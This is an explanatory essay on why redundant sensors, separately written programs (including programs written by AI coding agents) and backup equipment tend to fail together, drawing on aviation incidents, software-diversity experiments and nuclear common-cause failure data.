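Technicians on the ground first suggested switching off air data unit 3 if necessary, which changed nothing. They eventually worked out from the three readings that sensors 1 and 2 had probably frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2 instead, the computers dropped the stall protection and the aircraft flew normally again. The jammed sensors over Spain gave angles that were too high for a fast aircraft, whereas those at Perpignan gave angles too low for a slow one.

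Bureau Veritas' *Angle of attack sensors simultaneous positioning at high angle* (1991) had already ordered inspections or modifications of A320s because two sensors moving to high angles together could trigger a nose-down command.

### More sensors or different ones?

A majority vote among five sensors is sure to be correct only if no more than two are faulty. A forum contributor considered a case where careless washing ruins two-thirds of the sensors, however many there are. With n sensors, a correct majority would require n to be at least 2 × (2n/3) + 1, which is impossible for any positive n.

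Adding a sensor that relies on different physics can reduce error more than adding another copy, even if the different sensor is less accurate. Suppose an aircraft has one sensor with an error variance of 1. Adding an equally good copy whose errors correlate at 0.8 with the original's reduces the variance to 0.9. Adding a cruder sensor, with twice the variance but independent errors, reduces it to 0.67 if the more accurate reading gets twice the weight.

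Airbus has since added a check of this kind. A US Department of Transportation rule required many A320-family aircraft to have flight-control computers that better detect blocked angle-of-attack sensors, including several blocked at once. After reports of multiple blockages, a later rule from the department required upgrades across the family. According to another forum exchange, Rocket3837 and Fursty Ferret (2023), the new software compares each vane's reading with the load factor (the aircraft's lift divided by its weight). At a given speed and weight, a larger angle of attack produces more lift until the wing stalls. If the load factor changes and a vane does not move, the vane has probably jammed, so the software can reject two vanes even when they agree with each other.

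Checking how the readings changed over time might also have worked at Perpignan. A contributor in CONF iture and colleagues points out that the investigators could identify the frozen sensors because their readings had stopped changing. Such a check needs no extra hardware, though a steady cruise could trigger it if engineers made it too sensitive.

When redundant sensors all rely on the same physical principle, even a disagreement between them may not reveal which reading to trust. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice crystals obstructed the pitot tubes, the forward-facing probes that measure airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight-control system rejected the air data, as designed. The aircraft then descended into the Atlantic, and all 228 people on board died. In an A320 incident investigated by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, blocked drain holes in the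 pitot tubes produced wrong airspeeds in all three systems at various times. The computers detected the problem and issued an alert, but engine alerts pushed it off the screen.

Checks that use different physics can still share a weakness. Lift depends on airspeed as well as angle, so the load-factor check presumably relies on the pitot tubes, which ice could disable along with the vanes. The check also cannot replace the vanes it rejects. If the computers reject two of them, the aircraft switches to a mode with fewer protections, and the pilots themselves have to keep it from stalling.

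## Independence: why separately written programs fail together

Copies of a program share its design mistakes, so engineers sometimes have separate teams write different programs. This helps only if the programs fail on different inputs, and keeping the teams apart doesn't guarantee that. Two students who sit an exam in separate rooms work independently, but both may still get the hardest question wrong. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini write in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that early advocates of separately written programs used "independent" mainly to describe how the teams worked, and seem to have assumed that independent failures would follow.

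### The case for N-version programming

In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, and a computer runs them all on the same inputs and takes a vote on their outputs. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed it in the 1970s as a software equivalent of triplicated hardware.

The founding argument for multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs starts from sound premises. Software does not wear out but fails because of design faults, and a given fault usually causes a failure on the same inputs every time. Failures are treated as random because nobody knows which inputs will arrive. The argument then assumes that programmers who do not communicate will make different mistakes, which is less certain, since people with similar training can make the same mistake independently. It also assumes that different mistakes cause failures on different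 inputs, but if two programs have unrelated mistakes in code that runs only when a sensor breaks, one broken sensor can expose both.

Advocates concluded that if a vote could make up for individual mistakes, each program would need less testing. One proposal was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. Some engineers also hoped to test two programs by running both on huge numbers of inputs and treating every agreement as correct, without working out the right answers. That method cannot find a mistake that both programs share.

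By the mid-1980s, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310's wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs disagreed. Both systems had something safe to fall back on, so they only needed to detect a failure. An aircraft that has to keep flying on the result of a vote among its programs depends much more on those programs failing separately.

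### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of the argument in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor, using 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another.

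Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each one, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Any difference or crash counted as a failure.

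The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. The excess is 100.51 standard deviations, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

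The excess over chance was even greater for larger groups of programs. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, but if failures were independent, fewer than one such input would be expected in the whole experiment. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

The students' universities made little difference. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. Another Virginia program failed on only 71 inputs, and two of the Irvine programs failed on all 71.

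One of the shared faults concerned three points on a straight line. A program can recognise such points by measuring the angle at one of them between the other two. The angle is 180 degrees if the chosen point is in the middle and zero if it is at one end. More than one student forgot one of these cases. The fault caused one program to fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, because the rest of their code differed, but the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Four students made a subtler mistake by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs had to use.

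About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One possible explanation is that ordinary testing catches unusual mistakes and misses common ones, perhaps because test writers overlook the same cases. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an experiment with three reactor-shutdown programs that fits this explanation. Mistakes from the teams' shared specification made up 12 of the 104 faults found overall but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had greatly improved the programs, but most of the remaining faults were of the kind that voting handles worst.

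### The critics' objections

Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, disputed the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after the first results.

The main complaint was that the students had followed a casual classroom process and not true N-version programming, which the critics said had strict rules for isolating teams and communicating with them. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method's published definition, and that their programmers were at least as isolated as the critics' own, since some were 3,000 miles apart. The critics also thought 200 tests were far too few. But the students had already done their own testing before these tests, which were only an entry requirement, and the programs failed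 less often than any from the critics' laboratory for which failure rates were available.

Avižienis and Lyu also objected that a six-page specification left little room for variety, whereas one of their own experiments had used 64 pages. Knight and Leveson answered that the longer document was long because it prescribed algorithms and variables, which would make the programs more alike. Their reply is strong, because a specification that prescribes how to solve the problem exposes every team to the same mistakes.

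Joseph's objection to the definition of failure has more merit. Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Joseph argued that such a system gives a wrong output only when the wrong answers agree. Knight and Leveson replied that producing no answer is also a failure. Which definition fits depends on whether the machine can safely stop. A railway signal can turn red when three programs give three different answers, but a flight-control system has to keep working.

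Finally, the critics said their own experiment had found almost no identical faults. Knight and Leveson pointed out that nobody had tested those programs for independent failure, and that different faults can cause failures on the same input. A group that included Kelly also rejected independence after a later NASA-sponsored experiment with 20 programs from four universities.

Knight and Leveson defend their experiment's narrow conclusion well in their reply. They had claimed only that failures were not independent for this problem, not that N-version programming was useless. The critics' broader idea, that a better process would produce fewer shared failures, needed its own experiment.

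*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) gives some support to the idea that a clear specification and thorough testing can remove many shared failures. Thirty-four teams of students in Hong Kong wrote the same navigation program as in the NASA experiment, using a corrected specification and about 1,200 acceptance tests. In 100,000 further tests, only four programs failed. Pairs of them failed together on 57 inputs, and no three failed on the same input. If failures were independent, the four programs' failure rates would imply about 63 shared failures, so there was no overall excess. Individual pairs did show some dependence. One pair failed together on 25 inputs when chance implies about 8, while another never failed together when chance implies 17. Four faulty programs are too few to show that careful development produces independence.

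### Why hard inputs cause shared failures

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed mathematically that separately written programs should be expected to fail together. They considered all the programs that programmers might write for a job and defined θ(x) as the proportion of these programs that fail on input x. An input with a high θ is difficult.

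Writing a program is then like drawing one at random from this collection, and two teams work independently if the second draw does not depend on the first. On any given input x, each program fails with probability θ(x) and the failures are independent, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)².

In use, however, nobody knows which input will come next, so the probabilities have to be averaged over all inputs according to how often each occurs. Writing E for this average,

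P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²].

The average of a square is not the square of an average. The difference between them is the variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]², which measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another. Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is what the product rule gives. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In almost any real task, some inputs are harder than others, so the product rule is too optimistic.

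Suppose that 1% of inputs have a θ of 0.1 and the rest have a θ of 0. Each program fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs, or one in 1,000, so the product rule predicts that both fail on one in a million. The correct figure is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. If the first program fails, the input must be from the difficult 1%, where the second program has a one in ten chance of failing too.

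A low failure rate therefore doesn't show that programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which each program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, five of them voting would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the assumed variation in difficulty it would take 17.

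Majority voting can even make a system less reliable than a single program. Suppose 60% of programs fail on some rare kind of input and none fail on anything else. On that kind of input, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single program, so voting is less reliable overall, however rarely each program fails.

The model describes the average over all pairs of programs that teams might write. A particular pair may do much better, and two programs that fail on entirely different inputs will never fail together. Engineers also have no practical way to measure θ for a new job, because they would need many separately written programs. They can therefore learn from the model not to multiply failure rates, but they can't use it to calculate how often two particular programs will fail together.

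Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test the combined system. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, testers must see it handle about 46,000 demands without a failure. For one in a million, the rate the product rule usually predicts, they would need about 4.6 million.

Bishop describes a source of shared failures, error masking, that comes from the structure of the task rather than from programmers' difficulties. Suppose a program must raise an alarm if any of several conditions is true. A mistake in calculating one condition affects the output only when all the others are false, because otherwise the alarm is raised anyway. Say the others are all false on 10% of inputs, and two programs miscalculate the same condition, each on its own independent 1% of inputs. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. Both fail on 0.001%, which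 is ten times the rate expected if their failures were independent, even though the mistakes are unrelated.

The launch-interceptor task combines conditions in this way many times, and Bishop suspects that it may be something of a worst case, which is a fair reason not to treat the tenfold excess of 1986 as typical. But error masking cannot fully explain why programs fail together, because they also did so on the NASA navigation task, which offered little scope for masking.

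### Making different things difficult

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that all the teams draw from the same collection of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if the teams have to use different methods. An input might then be hard for programmers using method A and easy for those using method B, so each method needs its own difficulty, θA and θB. The chance that both programs fail becomes

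P(both fail) = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov, replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance can be negative, unlike a variance, two programs can in theory fail together less often than independent ones would. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that this term alone determines how the programs compare with independent ones.

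In the earlier example, 1% of inputs were difficult and had a θ of 0.1. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult for each of two methods. If none of the difficult inputs are the same for both methods, the two programs never fail together. If half are the same, both programs fail on one input in 20,000, which is still half the rate for two programs written with the same method. The methods could share only 1% of their difficult inputs for the rate to fall to the one in a million that independence implies. So moderately different methods may not reduce joint failures much.

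Negative dependence does occur in practice, at least between individual faults. Bishop describes a project in which researchers switched on known faults in pairs in early versions of some reactor-protection programs. Some pairs caused failures together far more often than they would by chance, and others far less often. In the extreme negative cases, one program's fault always gave a 1 when it should have given a 0, and the other's always did the reverse, so one of the two answers was always right, though only by luck.

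The easiest way to make teams use different methods is to require a different programming language for each, but Bishop found that the choice of language had little to do with how often programs shared faults. This makes sense if the hard part is the geometry or an unclear specification, because a programmer who misunderstands either will misunderstand it in any language.

### Programs written by AI

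Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs, have made it easy to produce many versions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. They had 23 language models, running in five agent tools, each write one program in each of three programming languages from the original specification. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs.

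The other 21 programs often failed together. At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Changing the vendor or the language did not prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent tools.

Most of the faulty programs mishandled two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many of the agents instead used the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, if two points are 2 units apart and a third is 0.1 units to one side of their midpoint, a circle of radius 1 contains them all, but their circumcircle has a radius of about 5. A program with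 this mistake would calculate that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 3.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle conditions seem hard rather than ambiguous, since they are fairly clear and the agents used a familiar formula that solves a slightly different problem. The specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles at limited precision, which led to errors in programs from one of Google's Gemini models. The students of 1986 had also made mistakes in these comparisons. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so models from different companies may pick up the same shortcuts, much as students do from the same textbooks.

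Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. The chance of getting a system with at least one failure fell much less, from 44% to 32%. The groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. Voting therefore dealt well with mistakes made by a single program but did little about those that many programs shared.

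None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any of the inputs. A vote among three of them would have been correct on every input, even though all three came from one tool and one company's models. In this experiment, at least, the quality of the programs mattered more than their variety.

A month later, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary programming problems in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve language models solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt, and left out problems that nearly every program solved or failed. Among programs that passed some basic tests but failed others, about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. The figure was about 72% on inputs at the limits of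 what a problem allowed, such as the largest permitted size.

Nogueira and colleagues compared the actual benefit of voting with the benefit it would have had if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the benefit expected under independence, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figures were 27% and 24%. The best pairing of models achieved 59% in groups of three. Mixing languages helped a little, and asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

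Programs that fail on different inputs may still have the same weakness. For one problem about a grid, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 different patterns of failure among 34 partly correct programs. Most of these patterns arose because the programs relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored how the values were arranged. Test results alone would therefore have made the programs seem more varied than they were.

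The study did not include the largest models, and some it tested, such as Claude 3 Haiku, were already old. The stronger models' failures had less in common with those of other models, so the exact percentages may not hold for newer ones. Contest problems are also short and precisely specified. Nogueira and colleagues consider them a best case for independence, since larger projects offer more chances to misread what the customer wants.

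### Are dependent versions worth the cost?

Les Hatton argued in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) that multiple versions of a program can still be worth having when their failures are not independent, an argument that Ron and colleagues take up. For a buyer, three versions are worthwhile if they are better than the single program that the same money would buy, even if they are not as good as three independent ones.

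The experiments show how much voting can gain, at least on average:

| Experiment | Failures per million inputs, one program | Failures per million inputs, vote of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 700 | 40 | About 18 times |
| Cai and colleagues | 1,390 | 3 | About 460 times |
| Ron and colleagues | 387 | 131 | About 3 times |

Any two of Cai and colleagues' 34 programs belong to 32 possible groups of three, and a failure the two share defeats the vote in every one. The figure in the table therefore counts each shared failure once for every group it defeats. Cai and colleagues counted it only once across all the groups, so their reported improvement of 900 to 20,000 times is based on a miscount.

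Estimates for the NASA experiment vary even more. Bishop gives an improvement of 4 times, the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply work out at 30 times, and Cai and colleagues give 80 to 330 times. All of these estimates show an improvement, but they differ so much that a designer has little basis for promising any particular gain on a new project.

An average can also mislead the buyer of a single voting system, who cannot easily find out how that system compares with the average. Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three in the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. In the NASA experiment, according to Bishop, between 60% and 80% of groups masked every failure, but about one in ten reduced failures by a fifth or less.

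A developer could spend the money on testing one program instead of writing a second, but testing brings diminishing returns. It tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones take longer to find and matter less. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Once a program reaches that stage, writing a second one may be the cheaper way to reduce failures further. In one industrial experiment, a second program took over when a check rejected the first one's output, which prevented about 70% of failures.

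Bishop concludes that diversity works best when the programs are already so reliable that they hardly need it. If each program has a 50% chance of being fault-free, a group of three has only a 50% chance of containing at least two fault-free programs. If each has a 90% chance, the group's chance rises to 97%. This calculation assumes that the programs' quality is independent, which would not hold if the specification were confusing, but it shows why N-version programming is no substitute for careful work on each program.

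Coding agents lower the cost of writing several versions but do less to change the argument. Ron and colleagues obtained 48 usable programs without hiring anyone to write them, so even a modest gain from voting may now be worthwhile. Somebody still has to write a clear specification, build the voter and keep every version up to date. Using only the best single model is cheaper and should be ruled out first. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the best model solved 98% of the problems alone, while the most reliable pairing of models solved 97% by voting.

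Airbus used separately written software in the A320, A330 and A340, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have limited the conversations between software and systems engineers that help to catch mistakes in the requirements. Such mistakes can matter more than programming errors. In a project Bishop describes, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote reactor-protection programs so carefully that comparing them revealed no programming faults. All the remaining faults came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. If the requirements had clearly specified the wrong behavior, all three programs would have implemented it, and voting would not have detected the error.

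## Common-mode failure: one cause, many parts

Separately written programs can share a specification or a difficult input. Pumps, generators and sensors can share much more, including a building, a fuel tank and a repair crew.

A common-mode failure needs a root cause, which damages a part, and a coupling factor, which is a shared feature that lets the same cause reach other parts. Suppose a mechanic overtightens a bolt on a pump and cracks the bolt. If the mechanic's hand slipped, the other pumps are probably fine. But if the manual gives the wrong setting, every pump serviced from that manual is at risk. Overtightening is the root cause in both cases, and the shared manual is the coupling factor in the second.

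### Coincidences and cascades

Backups can also fail together by coincidence, or in a cascade, where one failure causes the next. A hospital might lose two generators by coincidence if one has a flat battery and the other a cracked fuel pipe. If bad fuel from a shared tank stops both, that is a common-mode failure. If one stops and the other overheats under the full load, that is a cascade. A third identical generator protects well against coincidence and may prevent the overheating by sharing the load, but bad fuel from the same tank would stop it too.

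The Ariane 5 accident of June 1996 was a common-mode failure followed by a cascade. Both of the rocket's inertial units, which measured its motion, ran software carried over from Ariane 4. One step converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format with a maximum value of 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than its predecessor, so the number grew too large, and both units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. Their designers had chosen shutdown as the response to such errors because they expected random hardware faults, which would leave the other unit working. The cascade began when the main unit sent an error report that the flight computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

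The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Idaho National Laboratory keep a database of common-mode failures at American nuclear plants. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) lists four conditions that an event must meet. At least two parts in the same system of the same plant must fail or degrade, and the failures must occur close together in time. A shared cause and a coupling factor must link them. The cause must not be the failure of other equipment. This last condition excludes two pumps that stop because their shared power supply has failed. Risk analysts instead model the power supply as a separate part of the plant.

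Digital controls make it easy to confuse a single controller whose failure disables many pumps and valves with redundant controllers that fail together. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. The single controller is a built-in dependency, which an analyst can find by tracing the connections, while the joint failure of redundant controllers is a common-mode failure in the usual sense.

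### What backups share

Most of the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan were in basements, as was much of the switchgear that connected them to the plant. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and its diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami 14 to 15 metres high flooded the site. Only one of the 13 generators, in a separate building on slightly higher ground, could still supply power. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

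Maintenance can cause otherwise separate parts to fail together. In 1983 all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet leaked oil after take-off from Miami, because mechanics had fitted the same small part to each engine without its rubber seals. The crew shut down one engine as a precaution and then lost the other two. They restarted the engine they had shut down just in time to land.

In July 2006, a short circuit outside Sweden's Forsmark 1 nuclear plant sent a voltage surge into the plant, which disabled two of its four battery-backed power supplies. Two of the four diesel generators then started but could not connect, because the equipment that measured their speed ran on the two failed supplies.

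Ariane 5's inertial units shared a design, but using a second design might not have saved the rocket. The specification for the units left out Ariane 5's trajectory, so another team working from it would have had no warning that the number could grow so large. The reactor-protection programs from three countries also shared a specification, which was their weak point.

In *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021) counted 434 events in the US database by coupling factor. Grouped more broadly, their counts are:

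| What the parts shared | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the part or system | 196 | 45% |
| Maintenance schedule, procedure or staff | 137 | 32% |
| Surroundings, or the fluid inside them | 80 | 18% |
| Quality of hardware or installation | 14 | 3% |
| Operating procedure or staff | 7 | 2% |

The root cause and the coupling factor often differ in kind. In 80 of the events, the root cause was a defect inside the part, such as corrosion or metal fatigue. In 42 of those, the coupling factor was the maintenance schedule. Any pump can corrode, but pumps that go equally long between inspections may all have time to do so.

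### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to include shared causes in a calculation is the beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures come from causes that strike every copy at once, and that the rest are independent. If each part fails with probability p, then for n copies

P(all fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ.

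The first term is the shared cause, which does not depend on n. The second is the chance that all the copies fail separately. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the failures per million demands are:

| Copies | If failures were independent | With β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 50.9 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 50.0 |

The second copy makes the system about 20 times as reliable, whereas the product rule predicts a thousandfold improvement. The third copy removes less than 2% of the failures that remain with two. Reducing β to 0.005 while keeping two copies would remove 88% of those failures, so an engineer with two copies should usually reduce their shared causes of failure before adding a third.

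The model is crude because it assumes that either one part fails or all of them do. Real shared causes often disable two or three parts out of four. This matters if the plant can manage with one generator, because it could then survive some shared failures that the model treats as total.

### Alpha factors

Alpha factors fill that gap. For a group of m similar parts, α₁ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly one part fails, α₂ the fraction in which exactly two fail, and so on up to αₘ:

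αₖ = (events in which k parts fail) / (all failure events).

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with 184 events in which emergency diesel generators failed to start, treating every event as if it came from a pair of generators. Both generators failed in four of these events, so α₂ is 4/184, or 2.2%. β counts failed generators instead of events. Those four events account for 8 of the 188 failed generators, so β is about 4.3%.

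Ma and Kvarfordt estimate that, in groups of four generators, 98.7% of failures to keep running after a start involve one generator, 0.7% two, 0.5% three and 0.15% all four. Only about 12% of the events involving more than one generator disable all four, whereas the beta-factor model treats every such event as the loss of all four.

Most of these numbers come from plants' own failure reports. Two analysts check that each event belongs in the database and is coded correctly, a risk specialist compares the results with experience, and outside experts review them. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021) still concede in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* that the coding depends on engineering judgement. Analysts must judge how badly each part was degraded, whether the failures were close enough in time to matter, and how likely they were to share a cause.

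How analysts code an event affects how much it counts as a shared failure. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) describes a 2008 event in which poor maintenance made one of five diesel generators fail while running. The analysts gave each of the other four a degradation score of 0.1, in effect a one in ten chance of failing too. To apply the event to a plant with two generators, they averaged the chance of a double failure over the ten possible pairs. Four pairs include the failed generator, so their chance of a double failure is 0.1. For the other six, it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The average is 0.046, so the event counts as about a twentieth of a double failure.

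Ma and Kvarfordt's estimates of α₂ for pairs, based mainly on data from 2006 to 2020, vary widely:

| Part and type of failure | Events that disable both |
|---|---|
| High-voltage circuit breakers fail to close | 0.6% |
| Diesel generators fail to start | 0.8% |
| Electric pumps fail to start, all systems | 1.1% |
| Diesel generators fail to keep running | 1.4% |
| Electric auxiliary feedwater pumps fail to start | 3.7% |
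| Service-water strainers clog | 7.0% |
| Intake screens clog in extreme conditions | 15.3% |

Auxiliary feedwater pumps supply water that carries heat away from the reactor when the main supply stops. Strainers and intake screens keep debris out of the cooling water. They are prone to clogging at the same time because they filter water from the same river or sea.

The lower figures are based on very few shared failures. For the circuit breakers, the analysts found 57 separate failures and no shared ones. Their estimate is above zero because they start with an average for all kinds of parts, about 2% for a pair, and adjust it to fit each part's own record. The figure for diesel generators failing to start is based on a single shared failure, and its 90% uncertainty range is 0.1% to 2.2%.

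Shared causes matter a great deal even when they account for a small percentage of failures. Degonish, an engineer at a US power company, considers a diesel generator that fails to start about 2,220 times in a million demands. If failures were independent, two such generators would both fail about 5 times in a million. Degonish estimates that shared causes add about 19, for a total of 24. The pair fails about five times as often as the product rule predicts, although less than 1% of failure events disable both.

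### Separation, different designs and staggered testing

Putting backups in different places protects them from a local fire or burst pipe, but not from an event that spans the distance between them. At Fukushima, two generators stood in a separate building and were air-cooled, so they did not need the seawater pumps that the tsunami wrecked. But the water flooded their switchgear in the basement, which made them useless even though the generators themselves still worked.

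The NRC has tried to measure how much less often components fail together when they belong to different reactors at the same site. Its 2025 guidance, *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, reports that only ten of 341 shared failures from 1989 to 2021 affected more than one reactor, and six of those ten involved strainers. Until better estimates are available, analysts following the guidance multiply most of the alpha factors for shared failures by 0.1 when a group of components spans two reactors. In its example, this lowers the chance of losing all four diesel generators from 46 in a million to 4.6 in a million.

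That tenfold discount seems reasonable for design faults and maintenance mistakes, but much less so for weather and flooding. The search was preliminary and could have missed cases. According to the guidance, ice or sea life in the water intakes may couple two reactors as strongly as it couples parts within one. The only event in which diesel generators at two reactors failed together happened in extreme conditions in April 2003, and the analysts left it out of their estimates.

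Using different designs protects against a design fault in one of them, provided that they really are different. According to the NRC guidance, "a different manufacturer does not necessarily constitute a different design", so generators from several manufacturers generally stay in the same group if analysts use the same reliability data for all of them. Generators different enough to need their own data go into a separate group, and the calculation then assumes that the two groups share no causes of failure. The guidance describes this assumption as too optimistic, because both groups may still share surroundings and maintenance practices.

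In 1998 a US plant had failures in both its electric and its steam-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps. Having both kinds of drive protects against a power cut, since steam can turn a pump without electricity. But both kinds of pump used packing to seal the shaft, and the packing failed in both. The guidance recommends leaving such failures out of the standard calculation and treating them as an uncertainty, because there is too little data to estimate them. This is defensible for the calculation, but an engineer choosing a backup should still list every component the two machines share.

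Staggered testing means testing backups at different times. If a plant tests both backup generators on the first of each month, a fault that affects both can stay hidden for a month. Testing them alternately, two weeks apart, halves that time. Degonish notes that US plants test diesel generators this way, and that when one proves faulty, they must check within 24 hours that the other still works. Staggering repairs as well can reveal a mechanic's mistake on one generator before the mechanic repeats it on the other.

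The tests may still all miss the same faults. If the procedure is wrong, following it on different days won't help. A short test is also unlikely to reveal a fault that appears only after hours of running, and routine tests don't reproduce events such as a tsunami.

Staggering also complicates the statistics, because testing each generator separately gives two chances per cycle to find a shared fault, compared with one when both start together. An analyst who forgets this will misread the failure counts. In Degonish's example, the estimated chance that a shared cause stops both generators from starting ranges from 13 to 32 in a million for the same set of failures, depending on which kind of testing the analyst assumes in the data and in the formula.

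For each event, the database also records which defence might have prevented it. Ma and Kvarfordt rank better maintenance first, diversity fourth, and physical barriers much lower. This ranking is a good guide to everyday failures, but it gives little weight to rare disasters like Fukushima, where better maintenance would not have prevented the flooding.

### Can a backup make a system less safe?

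Some critics go further and argue that adding backups can make accidents more likely. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems have so many hidden interactions, and leave operators so little time to intervene, that serious accidents are bound to happen occasionally. Safety devices add parts and connections, and so add interactions that nobody has foreseen. For example, engineers added a metal plate to the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan as a safety feature late in its design. In 1966, the plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, which partly melted the fuel.

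The beta-factor example shows how this could apply to backups. Suppose each copy also has a 1 in 100,000 chance per demand of failing violently enough to wreck the whole system, perhaps by catching fire. The system then fails about 1,010 times per million demands with one copy, 71 times with two, 80 with three and 90 with four. The second copy still prevents most failures, but the third does more harm than good because it adds a fire risk and removes almost none of the shared failures.

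In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan, who had studied near-accidents with US nuclear weapons, gave three reasons why adding guards may not make a nuclear site more secure. Any new guard might help a thief. Guards may pay less attention if they expect a colleague to notice an intruder. Managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

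The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is a good example of overconfidence in a backup. Two rubber rings sealed each joint in its booster rockets, and the second was supposed to hold if the first leaked. By 1982 NASA had formally recognised that the second ring might not work as a backup, but some managers and engineers kept treating it as one. On 28 January 1986, both rings in one joint failed, and seven people died. The two rings were nearly identical, and the cold that morning had stiffened both.

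Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents. They found that on US aircraft carriers several people monitored each landing, and that this overlap helped them catch one another's mistakes. The crews trained constantly and any member could call off a landing, so good management seems able to reduce the risk of diffused responsibility. Some security companies and hospitals may not manage it as well.

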